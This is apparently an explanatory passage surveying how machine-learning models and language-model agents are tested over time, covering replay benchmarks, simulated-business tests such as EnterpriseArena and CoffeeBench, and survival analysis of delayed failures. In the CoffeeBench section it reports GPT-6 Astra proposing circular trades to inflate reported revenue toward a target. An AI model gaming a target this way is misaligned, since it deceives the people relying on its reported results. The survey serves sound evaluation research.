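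Wild-Time applies one protocol to five datasets and six tasks. The main version trains a model on everything up to a fixed date and reports its average and worst scores over the later periods. A second version trains a new model at each date and scores it on the next few periods. The table shows results for ordinary training in the main version. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

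| Task | Held-out cases from the training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The abstract reports an average drop of 20 percent, but the drops in these six rows average 11.5 points, or about 15 percent of the original score. Neither number estimates how much a typical model's performance declines over time, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets for their substantial, gradual drops and left sudden changes to other benchmarks.

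Even in these datasets, accuracy did not always fall steadily over time. The yearbook models, trained on photos from before 1970, did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. With ordinary training, their accuracy averaged 79.5 percent over the later years but was 63.1 percent in the worst period. Yao and colleagues also tried 12 other training methods, many designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

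Later work has mostly confirmed that result. Madaan and colleagues tried to predict what a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, would be in a future month or year. Some of their methods averaged past versions of the model, and another continued the trend from one version to the next. None consistently beat the latest version. When the researchers let the trend method use future data to find the best step size, the best step was often shorter than the trend suggested and sometimes went backwards, so the model's past changes were a poor guide to the changes it would need next.

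A model may do worse on later years because it has gone out of date or because the later cases are harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), which reanalyses data from Wild-Time, points out that cases can become harder when, for example, categories come to overlap. A model trained on the later years would then do badly on them too, so comparing the old model with a newly trained one separates the two explanations.

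Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, extended the protocol to every possible cutoff. They divided the record into periods, trained a model on all data through each period i, and scored it on every period j, producing a square table of scores M(i, j). Scores with j = i measure performance on held-out cases from the latest training period, and scores with j > i measure performance on later periods. "Decay" is the average score for j = i minus the average score for j > i.

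On yearbook photos from 1905 to 2013, the models that were best in their own period decayed fastest. One convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, fell from 92.8 percent to about 79 percent, while a simple network with no built-in knowledge of images fell only from 69.3 to about 62 percent. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use. But the convolutional network still led by 17 points on future years, so most users should prefer it despite its faster decay. Its lead disappeared only over the longest gaps, where every model scored close to chance. Choosing a model requires an estimate of its expected score over the period of use, not just its decay.

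Their text experiments also contain a leak of later data that is hard to avoid. All the main text models were built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, including those meant to use only papers from the early 2000s. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses on scientific papers, about three points for most models, partly to the vocabulary RoBERTa had already learned. Any replay with a pretrained model has this problem if the pretraining data extend past the cutoff.

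One solution is to test on events that haven't happened yet. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) sets up a benchmark in which models forecast activity in 400 popular software repositories, such as the number of new issues, and are scored as the data come in. No model can have trained on the answers. The drawback is that a five-year test takes five years to run.

### Nearly three years in a mine

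Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, but ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each stretch of tunnel. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise a location from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Two people walked the tunnels of an old silver mine in Germany with three phones, and the models learned to tell apart 95 classes, most of which combined a tunnel segment with a walking direction.

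The researchers tested the models in four stages. They began with a random split of the recordings, then held out a phone, then held out both a phone and a person. Finally, 34 months after the original recording campaign, they tested the unchanged models on new recordings. The held-out person made these with a phone that had not been on sale during the original campaign.

Precision here is the share of a model's predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over locations. Across 112 model configurations, median precision was 0.992 with the random split, 0.797 with a new phone and 0.532 with a new person and phone. Within each configuration, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 compared with a new phone and 0.41 compared with a new person and phone. The tests involved no long gap in time, so the 0.41 measures the effect of changing both the person and the phone.

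Much of the inflated score came from overlapping data. Each example was a 14-second window of 700 readings, and neighbouring windows could start one reading apart and share 699 readings. A random split therefore put near-copies of most test windows into the training set. The random split was also useless for choosing a model. Among the 96 configurations that used more than the overall strength of the field, the ranking under the random split had almost no correlation with the ranking for a new phone or a new person, although those two rankings agreed closely with each other.

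For the best set of inputs, median precision fell from 0.656 for a new person in the first campaign to 0.187 after 34 months, a loss of 47 points. Half of that loss arose because the researchers could reach only 42 of the 95 classes on the second visit and the other 53 counted as zero. On the 42 they could reach, precision was 0.422, against about 0.024 for guessing. The other half of the loss, about 23 points, is an upper limit on the effect of real change in the magnetic patterns, because it also includes the effects of the new phone and of errors in the location markers, which the researchers had to put back using old plans.

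Leaving out the missing locations can also make a model look better than it is. Models with one set of inputs made about 41 percent of their predictions for locations that were no longer part of the test. Their precision still looked competitive because it counted only predictions for the remaining locations. Platte and colleagues therefore report the share of predictions made for missing locations alongside precision.

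Platte and colleagues also trained the same configurations many times, because training results vary randomly. One configuration had a mean precision of 0.325 over 77 runs, about 31 times chance, and easily passed a statistical test against chance. But 34 of the runs had collapsed and predicted the same location every time. The 5 percent quantile, the level that only the worst 5 percent of runs fall below, was 0.03 times chance. They would approve a configuration only if this quantile is several times higher than chance.

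A developer who tested the finished model would notice such a collapse immediately. The danger is greater when a system retrains automatically, because each update is another chance for a collapse. The 5 percent quantile can also miss rarer failures. In another configuration, 8 of 282 runs reached only about 0.7 instead of 0.94, but these were too few to affect the quantile.

After 34 months, four configurations still had 5 percent quantiles between 0.34 and 0.42, well above the stricter threshold of ten times chance, or 0.238. But a system that is right about 40 percent of the time may not be good enough for someone lost in a mine. The evidence is also limited, because there were two people per mine and the later test consisted of two walks. Nobody measured the models in the 34 months between the campaigns, so we don't know when the loss occurred.

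### Scoring a trajectory

Loan data give a fuller example of a trajectory. In the preprint *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on the loans issued before 2010 to predict default, then scored it separately on the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018.

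Every year has two scores. A is the AUC, here the chance that the model ranks a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. C is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and the actual default rate among loans with similar predictions. Rahman and Tabassum measure how much the two scores move from year to year by the volatility

V = [ Σ ( |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁| ) ] / (T − 1)

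where the sum runs from the second year to the last and T is the number of years, here nine. If the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and the calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.03, that year adds 0.03 to the sum.

They compared four ways of maintaining the model. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to fit the previous year's outcomes but leaves the ranking of borrowers essentially unchanged. Retraining builds a new model from the previous three years of loans. The last policy recalibrates, retrains or does both, but only when the data have shifted enough.

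| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Updated after a shift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Recalibrating every year cut the mean calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026 but raised volatility from 0.032 to 0.042. An average over the nine years would have shown only the improvement. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that volatility rose because the yearly adjustment overreacts to noise. If defaults are unusually high one year, the corrected model will predict too many the next.

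Volatility is an odd measure to minimise by itself, because a sudden improvement raises it as much as an equally sudden decline, and a model that is equally bad every year gets the best possible score, zero. Counting only declines ranks the two models in the same order here, with 0.019 for the frozen model and 0.024 for the recalibrated one.

The statistical support is weaker than it appears from the table. To estimate the uncertainty, Rahman and Tabassum drew nine years at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the volatility 1,000 times. But volatility depends on the order of the years, and drawing them at random destroys that order. If nine yearly values rise by 1 each year, for example, the average step between neighbours is 1, but drawing the values at random raises it to about 3. The same distortion appears in the results, where the frozen model's actual volatility of 0.032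 lies outside its 95 percent interval of 0.033 to 0.078. We therefore can't use these intervals to judge whether the difference between 0.032 and 0.042 is more than chance.

The policy with the lowest volatility also had an unfair advantage. Rahman and Tabassum tried 23 distinct variants on the same nine years and picked the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. According to their description of the method, they also derived the candidate thresholds from the shifts in those years. Nobody could have known in 2010 which variant would turn out best, so a fair replay would have chosen the variant using early years and scored it on later ones.

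The preprint illustrates how to score a trajectory, but it uses only one dataset, one type of model and one sequence of nine years, so it can't establish that yearly recalibration makes models less stable in general.

### Waiting for the outcome

The preprint has a further problem that affects replay tests in many fields. Rahman and Tabassum assume that the outcomes of each year's loans are available by the time they evaluate that year, which they list among the study's limitations. In reality, a lender has to wait for those outcomes. Label maturity is the point at which the outcome of a decision is known, and Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time before it the "blind period". This period lasts days or weeks for card fraud, because customers have to notice and report a false charge, and can last months or years in medicine.

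Suppose every loan runs for three years. A loan issued in June 2014 can default at any time until June 2017, so the bank can't be certain of repayment until then. On 1 January 2015, only loans issued by the start of 2012 have run their full term. A model retrained that day on the loans of 2012 to 2014, with their final outcomes, would be using information from as late as the end of 2017. A replay limited to information available at the time would have to train it on loans from 2009 to 2011. The yearly recalibration would also have to use the loans of 2011 rather than those of 2014.

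If the loans in the preprint ran for three years, even the frozen model would have been trained on some outcomes that were not yet known at the cutoff. The earliest loans date from June 2007 and would have ended in June 2010, six months after the cutoff. The retrained model would have had this advantage every year, so some of its lead in AUC could come from outcomes that no bank would have known in time.

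Using only the outcomes the bank knows so far causes a different error. Suppose the bank issued 1,000 loans in 2014, of which 200 will eventually default, but only 40 have done so by the end of the year. If the tester counts the other 960 as repaid, the default rate appears to be 4 percent instead of 20. If the tester drops the loans that are still running, the data include only loans that defaulted early and loans that customers paid off early, and neither group is typical.

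The tester can choose an outcome that is known sooner, such as default within the first 12 months. The model then learns about recent borrowers after one year instead of three. But it learns only about early defaults, and in a recession like the one in the invented example, many defaults would come later because borrowers would live on their savings at first.

Monitoring applicants while their outcomes are pending can reveal only some changes. Solozobov introduced artificial shifts into about 590,000 card transactions and monitored them without the true outcomes. The method detected every shift that changed the transactions themselves, but none that changed only their relation to fraud. A replay should impose the same wait for outcomes on monitoring as on retraining. Otherwise it will show the bank responding to a problem it could not yet have seen.

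### One history, partly recorded

A replay can test a model only on events that happened. The American economy grew every year from 2010 to 2018, so those nine years of loan scores don't test a model in a new recession. Moving the cutoff produces more scores, but they all come from the same sequence of events, and even a long record may include only a few distinct economic regimes.

Past decisions also determined which outcomes are in the record. The preprint's data cover only loans that the lender granted, about 20 percent of which ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. This matters most where a new model disagrees with the old policy. Suppose a bank once approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would also approve 700, including 100 the bank had rejected. Of the new model's 700, the record has outcomes only for the 600 the bank also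 approved, and 60 of those defaulted. If 10 of the other 100 would default, the new model's default rate is 10 percent. If 50 would, it is nearly 16 percent. The replay can't show which rate is right. A bank can reduce the problem by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and recording what happens, though it will lose money on some of them.

In medicine, the record usually contains an outcome for every patient, but treatment has influenced it. A model may correctly rate a patient as likely to die without urgent care. If doctors recognised the danger and saved the patient, the prediction counts as a mistake in the replay. A hospital that relied on such a test could prefer a model that rates these patients as safe, even though they survived only because doctors treated them urgently.

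## Tests in simulated years

A simulated-years test puts the system in a modelled world that runs for months or years of simulated time and reacts to what the system does, so each decision changes later situations. In a replay test, the record stays the same whatever the system does. If a bank's model approves too many risky loans in the 2014 part of a replay, the applicants of 2015 still arrive as they did in reality, and the bank still has money to lend them. A real bank would have less to lend after its losses, and some of its customers might have gone elsewhere. A simulated-years test models these consequences.

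A simulator can also supply outcomes that no record contains, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. These outcomes depend on the simulator's rules, which may not resemble reality. In most of the recent simulator tests, a language-model agent runs a business. Vending-Bench, an early example from 2025, simulated a vending machine, and the tests of 2026 simulate whole companies.

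### The parts of a simulated world

The simulator holds the full state s of the world, such as a company's cash, customers and debts, but the agent sees only part of it, through reports and the answers to its queries. After each action a, the simulator calculates the next state:

s(t+1) = f( s(t), a(t), x(t), ε(t) )

Here x stands for outside conditions the agent can't influence, such as interest rates, and ε stands for chance. In a replay, the next period's data don't depend on a(t).

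A simulation can take outside conditions from recorded data and use formulas for how customers react to the agent. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using a year of recorded daily demand for 98,843 products on the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The simulator multiplies the recorded demand by factors for the hour of the day, the shop's rating, the age of the listing and the price. The price factor is (p / p₀)^−k, where p is the agent's price, p₀ is a reference price and k is the product's sensitivity to price. If k is 2, a price 10 percent above the reference cuts orders by about 17 percent.

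The simulated environment may also respond to what the agent does. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company with a competitor that regularly raises customers' expectations. The competitor copies part of the agent's general improvements, so the more the agent has improved its product overall, the more the competitor can raise expectations. It copies improvements for one specific group of customers more slowly.

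Many actions take effect only later. The simulator stores their effects as pending events, usually hidden from the agent, and applies each one on its date. The run ends on a fixed date or at a failure such as bankruptcy, and the tester scores the final state, for example by the remaining cash.

### Eleven years as a finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a test with one of the longest horizons. A language-model agent acts as the chief financial officer of a consumer lender for 132 monthly steps. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

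Each month the agent can make up to 20 queries to check the cash balance, read past records, analyse the market so far or project future cash from its own assumptions. It then takes exactly one action: close the books (which produces accurate accounts up to that month), ask for new money, or pass. Closing the books therefore rules out raising money that month, but an agent that never closes them has to rely on fragments and old reports. The agent's conversation history resets every month, so it has to write down whatever it needs to remember.

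A request for money succeeds with probability p × m, where p depends on the market and m on the company. If the agent sells shares, m is 0.75ⁿ after n successful rounds, so it falls to 0.42 after three. If the agent borrows, m stays at 1 until debt reaches half of equity, then falls linearly to zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70 to 100 percent of the amount requested, and the money arrives one to six months later, with each delay equally likely.

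Because of this delay, a company that waits too long to ask for money can run out even if its request succeeds. For example, a company that loses $2 million a month and asks with $6 million left will run out in the fourth month, so it survives only if the money arrives within four months. If the request succeeds, the chance of that is four in six. If the company asks with $10 million left, the money from a successful request will always arrive in time.

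The final score for a surviving company is

5 × revenue of the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of queries

A company with $10 million in revenue, $20 million in cash and 400 queries behind it would score $68 million.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and reported averages over five runs. Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and one with more than 14, also played the simulation. Names such as "9B" give a model's size in billions of parameters.

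| Player | Runs survived (%) | Mean months | Months passed without action (%) | Mean score ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 131 | 2 | 152.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 117 | 58 | 78.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50 | 96 | 83 | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 69 | 82 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 63 | 70 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 68 | 61 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 69 | 95 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 50 | 76 | 0 |
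| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 | 50 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 43 | 99 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 43 | 83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 38 | 93 | 0 |

Survival accounts for most of the differences in score. GLM-5 survived one of its five runs. The other four scored zero, so the surviving run must have scored about $146 million, close to the experts' average.

The experts closed the books in 94 percent of months and asked for money only four or five times each on average. They still raised more than twice as much as Qwen3.5-9B, the best model, because they asked for more money and succeeded more often. Their results don't point to a single winning strategy, since the mean and spread of their borrowing imply that one expert borrowed nothing and the other about $152 million. They may also have had the advantage of knowing the simulated company before they played, because two experts with the same years of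 experience had checked the simulator's accounts for Han and colleagues.

GPT-5.4 failed mostly by doing nothing. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it began with nine queries and correctly noted that the company might soon need to raise capital. It dropped the idea after a cash projection with default assumptions showed cash rising. This looked right for two years, as cash climbed from $15 million to $40 million. Cash then fell to $1.9 million in month 34, recovered to $15 million by month 52 and fell again. In month 58 the agent wrote that cash was healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The company had about $0.55 million left and went bankrupt a month later.

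Qwen3.5-397B made many more queries but hardly acted on the results. In the run described, it never closed the books, and it first requested money in month 33, when it had $261,000 left and the money could no longer have come in time.

### What one history can show

Han and colleagues report that most failures cluster around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turn from favourable to adverse. The experts had built up more than $150 million in cash beforehand, but most models had not. Han and colleagues conclude that the models fail to prepare for change.

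Agents that barely acted also ran out of cash after 38 to 43 months on average, so another possible cause of the failures is that the company's money lasts only about that long unless someone raises more. The averages may also combine early and late failures. Three failures in month 33 and two in month 59 would produce GPT-5.4's reported mean of 43 months and spread of 14, and similar mixtures fit several other models' results. This is consistent with the two runs described, in which one company was nearly bankrupt in month 34 and the other had almost no cash in month 33.

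The dates also show that months 40 to 60 were not a recession. The outside conditions follow real data from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates disguised so that models can't recognise events. Those months correspond to May 2018 to January 2020, when interest rates were higher than in 2015 but the American economy was still growing and the pandemic had not yet reached it. The simulated lender may well have had a hard time even without a recession.

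All the runs share one economic history, which isn't enough to settle the matter. The company's margins, customer growth and the outcomes of its requests vary randomly between runs, but interest rates, unemployment and share prices always follow the same path. EnterpriseArena therefore covers eleven years but has no scenario grid, so it corresponds to a single row of the table in the earlier loan example.

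Moving the adverse period to month 20 or month 90, or removing it, could help identify why companies fail. If the failures moved with it, the change in conditions would be the likely cause. If companies still failed around months 33 and 59, the likely cause would be the lack of new money. Running eleven models five times each on the original history and these three variants would take 220 runs.

Five runs per model is also a small sample. Han and colleagues stress that the 9B model survived 80 percent of its runs and its 397B relative 20 percent, but that is a difference between four runs and one. If both models had the same chance of surviving, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear up to 11 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the smaller model is better. The evidence that the 9B model outperforms the other models as a group is stronger, because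 the other nine models with five runs each survived only 4 of their 45 runs.

The survival rate in the abstract also needs correcting. The abstract reports that 16 percent of runs survive, but the eleven models in the results average 19 percent. The average is 16 percent, or 8 runs in 50, only if Gemini-3.1-Pro is excluded. Gemini's 50 percent survival rate is impossible with five runs, and its other averages are consistent with two runs, one of which survived.

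### Four more simulated businesses

Two other tests from 2026 use the same format as CEO-Bench and MerchantBench. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a startup that takes on contract work. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six agents each run a firm. The five tests differ in what changes around the agent and what they compare it with.

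| Test | Horizon | Change from outside | Runs per model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | One recorded history | 5 | Two finance experts |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Competitor, customer tastes, economic cycle | 3, with one random seed | Fixed rules |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | None at random | 3, with different seeds | A greedy rule |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | One recorded year of demand, random supplier problems | 3 in each of two frameworks | Fixed rules, three people |
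| CoffeeBench | 90 days | Five other firms, weather, a festival, a supply shock | 3 | Fixed rules, doing nothing |

YC-Bench leaves out random outside events to concentrate on hidden information. The agent runs a startup that begins with $200,000 and eight employees. With about a third of clients, the work at least triples once the agent accepts a job, and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. Missing the deadline costs 35 percent of the advertised fee. These clients pay as well as the others, so the agent can recognise them only by its own failures. Because it sees only its last 20 turns, it has to keep their names in its notes. Honest clients reduce the work on later jobs by up to half as they come to trust the company.

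Three of the twelve models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) finished with more than $1 million on average, while seven finished below their starting capital. The top three rarely accepted jobs from the bad clients. Half of the models accepted such jobs more often than they would have by choosing at random, and He and colleagues attribute 47 percent of bankruptcies to the failure to detect bad clients. Writing down a good rule did not guarantee that a model would follow it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn.

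CEO-Bench comes closest to a grid. The agent runs a company that starts with $1 million and no customers, and it sets prices, advertising, research and much else through 34 tools. It can't see customer satisfaction directly and has to infer it from cancellations, complaints and similar signs. Chen and colleagues reran the simulation with weaker competitors and with none, and the task generally became easier as the competitor weakened. They tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, so the result doesn't show whether a different competitor would change the ranking of models.

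All the main runs of CEO-Bench also use the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of chance events. The simulator generates random events separately for each component, so many of them are the same across runs. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Much of that difference must come from the model making different choices in each run.

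### Simple rules as opponents

None of the 16 models in CEO-Bench did as well as a rule-based baseline. The baseline sets fixed prices, sells mainly to one group of customers, spends fixed amounts on advertising and development, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It does no market research or negotiation and uses no language model. The best version of the baseline finished with $15.8 million, while the best run of the best model, Claude Fable 5, finished with $12.6 million. Only two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had any run that finished above the starting $1 million.

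The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules on the same random seed and kept the most profitable, so the winning version suits that sequence of events. The rules also have the best advertising channel for each group built in, while an agent has to discover it from its sales data. A fairer baseline would be tuned on other seeds and learn about the channels as it ran. It might still win, but we can't tell from these results.

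The baseline shows that the simulated company can earn far more than most models made. Chen and colleagues also estimate an upper limit of about $2.2 billion. They assume that the company wins and keeps every group of customers, then multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for friction. They present this limit as a rough guide to the room for improvement, and nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes near it.

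In MerchantBench, the baseline replaces products that have stopped selling or have supplier problems with others from the daily market report. It started with 3,000 yuan and ended with about 24,500. Six of the 16 pairings of a model with an agent framework (the software that handles the model's tools and memory) did worse than the baseline, and the best pairing averaged 59,500 yuan. Three people with no experience of running an online shop averaged 217,600 yuan, so the task doesn't require unusual expertise.

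CoffeeBench compares models with two baselines: a roaster that does nothing, which loses $2,806 over the 90 days, and one that follows sensible rules, which earns $3,163 on average. Three of the eight models earned less than the rule-based roaster. But that roaster's three runs had a standard deviation of $3,475, so its average has a standard error of about $2,000. GLM-5.3, which earned $2,644, may be just as good. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210 on average, so it is probably worse than the rule-based roaster, though still better than doing nothing.

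### What the score and the horizon reward

The formula for the final score also affects which strategy looks best. CEO-Bench counts only the cash on the last day. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation. Both still finished among the top three. Under EnterpriseArena's formula, a company without revenue would be worth only its cash. A buyer who wants an agent to keep a business going should prefer a score that also counts revenue, or at least check how many customers are left.

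Chen and colleagues rank the models by their best run of three, which favours those that take large risks. Someone who will run one company once needs to know the whole range of outcomes. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs ended in bankruptcy, and its average is about $3.8 million if those count as zero. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost most of its money, and its best result was $365,000.

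A short horizon can make a good investment look like a loss. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 spent heavily early on and was down to about $626,000 on day 30, before making $12.6 million. Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, told the agents about the shorter period, and found that no model finished above its starting balance. They take this as a sign that models are weak even at short-term goals, but a company with no customers on day 1 may need more than 50 days to recover its costs. Comparing the result with the profit a good strategy can make in 50 days would make it easier to interpret.

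### Agents that stop working

A long simulation also tests whether an agent keeps working at its task. MerchantBench gives the agent a chance to act every 12 hours, or 730 times in the year. For each run, Shi and colleagues recorded the share of these chances that the agent used in its least active 30-day stretch. People never missed a chance to act. The averages for the 16 pairings ranged from 11 to 99 percent.

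The reasons varied. On day 282 of one run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the length of the test as 285 days and stopped filling empty places in the shop, with 83 days still to go. It corrected the mistake only after day 285. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods, although it still had useful options. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to 3 on day 322.

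A 30-day test would have missed all three. But activity alone doesn't bring success. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with 40,900 yuan in the simpler of the two frameworks, where it was active almost all the time, and 52,900 yuan in the other, where it acted less often.

The framework made a larger difference for Qwen3.7-Max, which averaged 20,700 yuan in the simpler framework and 59,500 in the other, though the second average comes from three runs with widely varying results. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with their makers' coding tools than with a minimal program that Chen and colleagues wrote. These scores therefore depend on both the model and the software it runs with.

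### From one world to another

A model's success in one simulated business is a poor predictor of its success in another. GPT-5.4 failed every run of EnterpriseArena, but in YC-Bench it never went bankrupt and finished with more than $1 million on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best survival rate in EnterpriseArena but went bankrupt in two of three runs in YC-Bench. The instructions may explain part of GPT-5.4's reversal. YC-Bench's instructions require the agent to have work under way at all times, and they list the steps to repeat every turn. In EnterpriseArena, the agent may pass, and GPT-5.4 did so in 99 percent of months.

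Results also go out of date quickly. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7's best run ended with $71,000, while its successor, Opus 4.8, reached $2.4 million. GPT-5.5 ended with $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. EnterpriseArena's scores are for models available in March 2026, and newer ones may not fail in the same way.

CoffeeBench tested several newer models, each running one of two coffee roasters for 90 days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, two farms and two shops. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also earned the most as the tested model, about $15,900, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,400 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,600. Each model had three runs, so the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance, but both are clearly ahead of the rest. The top two sold at higher prices, and Sonnet 5.5 also paid much less for its beans. In its runs, copies of itself ran all the other firms,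 which may have helped or hindered it.

The other firms are part of the test conditions, as interest rates are in EnterpriseArena. Sugiura and colleagues showed how much they can affect the results by giving both roasters a revenue target and changing the model that ran the rival. GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades, in which the two roasters sell goods back and forth at inflated prices to report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, while other rivals often accepted. If the test had used only Sonnet 5.5 as the rival, it would have recorded GPT-6 Astra's proposals but no circular trades.

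## Failures that appear late

A delayed failure becomes visible well after its cause. A tester needs three dates to describe one: when the cause occurred, when it first did harm, and when someone detected it. Suppose the bank updates its loan model in January 2015, and the new version overrates borrowers who have savings but insecure jobs. The first of these borrowers defaults in March 2017, 26 months after the update. The bank attributes the early losses to bad luck and doesn't find the fault until October 2017, seven months after the first default.

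The model would have passed a two-year test, because the test would have ended before any harm occurred. A test that ended in the summer of 2017 would have recorded some losses, but a tester who looked only at the overall default rate might not have noticed them. A longer test helps when harm comes late, and closer inspection helps testers notice harm sooner once it has begun, although a lender still has to wait to learn how its loans turn out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model in limited internal use showed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

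### Exposure and rising hazard

A failure can also come late simply because the system has been running for a long time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next period, given no failure so far. If the hazard is the same value h in every period, the chance of failing at some point in T periods is

1 − (1 − h)^T

since the system has to get through each period, with a chance of 1 − h each time. A monthly hazard of 2 percent gives a 21.5 percent chance of failure over 12 months, 70 percent over 60 months and 93 percent over 132 months, the horizon of EnterpriseArena. But the system hasn't become any worse. If it is still running after 131 months, its chance of failing in the next month is 2 percent, as it was at the start. The longer run only adds exposure, meaning more occasions to fail.

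In a truly delayed failure, the hazard rises with time. The table compares two invented systems. System A's hazard is 2 percent every month. System B's hazard starts at 0.05 percent in the first month and rises by 0.05 percentage points each month, reaching 2 percent in month 40.

| Horizon | System A failed (%) | System B failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21.5 | 3.8 |
| 60 months | 70.2 | 60.3 |
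| 132 months | 93.1 | 98.9 |

System B looks far safer than system A after one year, but after eleven years more copies of B than of A have failed. A buyer who will replace the system after five years should still prefer B.

The difference also determines which tests are worth running. With a constant hazard, many short runs can replace a few long ones. The tester learns as much from watching 120 copies of system A for one month as from watching one copy for ten years and restarting it after each failure. With month-long runs of system B, the tester would measure a hazard of 0.05 percent no matter how many runs they made.

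### Survival curves and unfinished runs

A survival curve plots the share of runs that have not yet failed against time. With the share on a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard gives a straight line, because the same fraction of the remaining runs fails in each period. The curve steepens if the hazard rises and flattens if it falls.

Some runs end before they fail, because the test is over or the budget has run out. Statisticians call these runs censored. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) warns against discarding them, since the time they survived is information too. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, keeps each run in the calculation for as long as the tester observed it. For every date with a failure, the tester divides the number of failures d by the number of runs n still under observation just before it, and multiplies the shares that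 survived:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose a tester starts ten runs. Two fail in month 6, the tester stops four others in month 8 to save money, and one of the remaining four fails in month 10. The estimated survival after month 10 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 60 percent. Excluding the four stopped runs would give 50 percent, and counting them as successes would give 70 percent. The method works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of failure. If the tester had instead stopped those four runs because the runs were nearly bankrupt, 60 percent would be too optimistic.

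*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs with eight language models. Each agent could take a small reward immediately or wait through 20 steps for one twice as large, as in the marshmallow test for children. Taking the small reward counted as a failure, and runs that lasted all 20 steps were treated as censored. The paper reports that 6.2 percent of runs failed at the start and 17.6 percent failed overall. Agents that got past the start therefore failed at an average rate of about 0.7 percent per step, so the risk was greatest at the beginning.

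The agents explained their late failures differently from their early ones. In the first six steps, 42.6 percent of the agents that gave in cited impulse or craving, compared with 16 percent in the last six. Fatigue accounted for almost 20 percent of the late explanations. These explanations may not reflect the real causes, since the models wrote them, often while playing an assigned character. But a tester who had read only the early failures would have had a poor idea of the late ones.

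### Does an agent's hazard rise or fall?

A survival curve that pools different tasks can show a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 10 percent per step, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 1 percent. The pooled hazard starts at 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, the surviving runs are mainly on easy tasks, and the pooled hazard is about 2.2 percent.

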